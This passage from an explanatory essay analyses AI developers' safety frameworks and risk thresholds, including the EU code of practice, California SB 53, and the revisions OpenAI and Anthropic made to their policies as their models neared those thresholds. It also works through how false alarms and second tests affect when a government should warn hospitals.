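The European Union's code of practice lets developers choose their thresholds but regulates their form. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. This ensures that developers always have a further threshold to watch for, although the code does not specify how far below the level of danger it should be. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI explained in May 2026 how its practices align with both sets of rules, and OpenAI (2026) describes some of its internal practices as exceeding legal requirements.

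### Vague triggers

Most thresholds depend on words such as "significantly" or "meaningful", which leave room for a company to reach the conclusion it prefers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked, and that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

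That gap became important 16 months after OpenAI adopted the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI defines a Critical model in cybersecurity as one that can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company paused a significant number of research workloads until it could move them to more secure environments. It had treated a model as High in February, six months before it suspected that Astra was Critical, but that was not enough time to finish the security upgrades.

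Companies object that exact triggers become outdated. Anthropic dropped its predefined tests in 2024 because they might miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold they were meant to represent. Microsoft also prefers qualitative thresholds while the understanding of these risks is still developing. A fixed score on a benchmark like CyberGym would indeed soon have stopped distinguishing between models. But a developer can still use a score to trigger further testing automatically, then have people judge whether the model fits a written description of the danger. The score can be a rough indicator because a false alarm leads only to extra testing.

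### Thresholds revised as models approach them

Critics also complain that developers change a threshold when a model gets close to it. Their main example is Anthropic's 24 February 2026 rewrite of its policy. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. As GovAI explains, this implied that the company would pause if it could not make a model safe enough.

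The new version removed that language and turned the most demanding safeguards, such as protecting weights from theft by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections. It now commits to delaying development in only two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one.
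- Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models have good safety measures, and Anthropic's own are weaker.

It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change partly to a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic also argued that governments had acted slowly, that no company could meet the highest security standards alone, and that a developer that paused alone would let less careful ones set the pace of development. GovAI reports another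 argument, that thresholds requiring very costly safeguards gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached them.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the revision broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI was also critical at first, particularly because Anthropic became more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. It later became more positive, since the old policy had always contained an escape clause and the new Risk Reports explain why the company goes ahead. It concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep.

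The timing makes the revision harder to defend. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, then defined as fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later Anthropic abolished that threshold and kept only a much higher one. It is met only if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In July Anthropic clarified that a constant pace would not count, even if AI was offsetting a slowdown from other causes. This is a reasonable definition of runaway progress, but it leaves a wide range of lower capabilities with no threshold. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding responses.

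The February version also dropped all references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. GovAI found no explanation for the removal. Six weeks after the change, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted access to it. A developer can therefore respond without a written threshold, but outsiders had no commitment to hold Anthropic to.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has revised its rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023.

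Some revision is unavoidable because thresholds written in 2023 were guesses about models that did not yet exist. A developer could make its revisions more credible by applying them only to models that have not yet entered testing.

### False alarms

Low thresholds produce many false alarms. If the threshold is 4.8 per cent, an agency that acts on probabilities just above it will be responding to a false alarm about 20 times in 21. Each response may be justified, but after a dozen false alarms, hospitals may ignore the next warning. Precaution can also weaken the case for wider action. Anthropic found that when it added safeguards without being sure a model had crossed a threshold, its uncertainty gave other companies and governments little reason to do the same.

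Agencies can reduce the problem by making the first response a second test. Suppose 5 per cent of new models are dangerous, and a quick test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. A flagged model has a 19 per cent chance of being dangerous. A slower, independent test then flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. If it also flags the model, the probability rises to 79 per cent, which justifies a costly response. If it does not, the probability falls to 4.7 per cent, just below the threshold in the earlier example. The second test prevents most unnecessary interventions, but a model it clears could still be dangerous. The test also takes time, which the agency has to include in R when it sets the alarm.

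### Developers who have not adopted a threshold

A company's threshold binds only that company. The twelve developers in METR's comparison did not include Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek, whose open-weight models led the field in cyber capabilities in 2026. Z.ai has since co-written a framework for open-weight releases, but nobody can make a competitor follow it. Anthropic's commitments are conditional for the same reason. It promises to match its competitors' precautions, but it does not promise to accept falling far behind those competitors.

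Shared rules would help. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on successive limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, though the exact threshold remains open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). GovAI argues that companies that blame competition for their weaker commitments should campaign harder for regulation. The European and Californian rules bind some developers but let each one write its own thresholds.

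A government can still set thresholds for its own responses, because it does not need a developer's consent to warn hospitals. It can base them on closed models and use the time before public models catch up. If hospitals need 12 months to prepare, the government tests every three months, and public models follow closed ones after four months (the short end of the AI Security Institute's range), the threshold has to allow for 11 months of growth (12 + 3 − 4). With the same 20-hour danger level, 4.7-month doubling time and allowance of 1.5, the government should start warning hospitals when the best closed model scores 2.6 hours.
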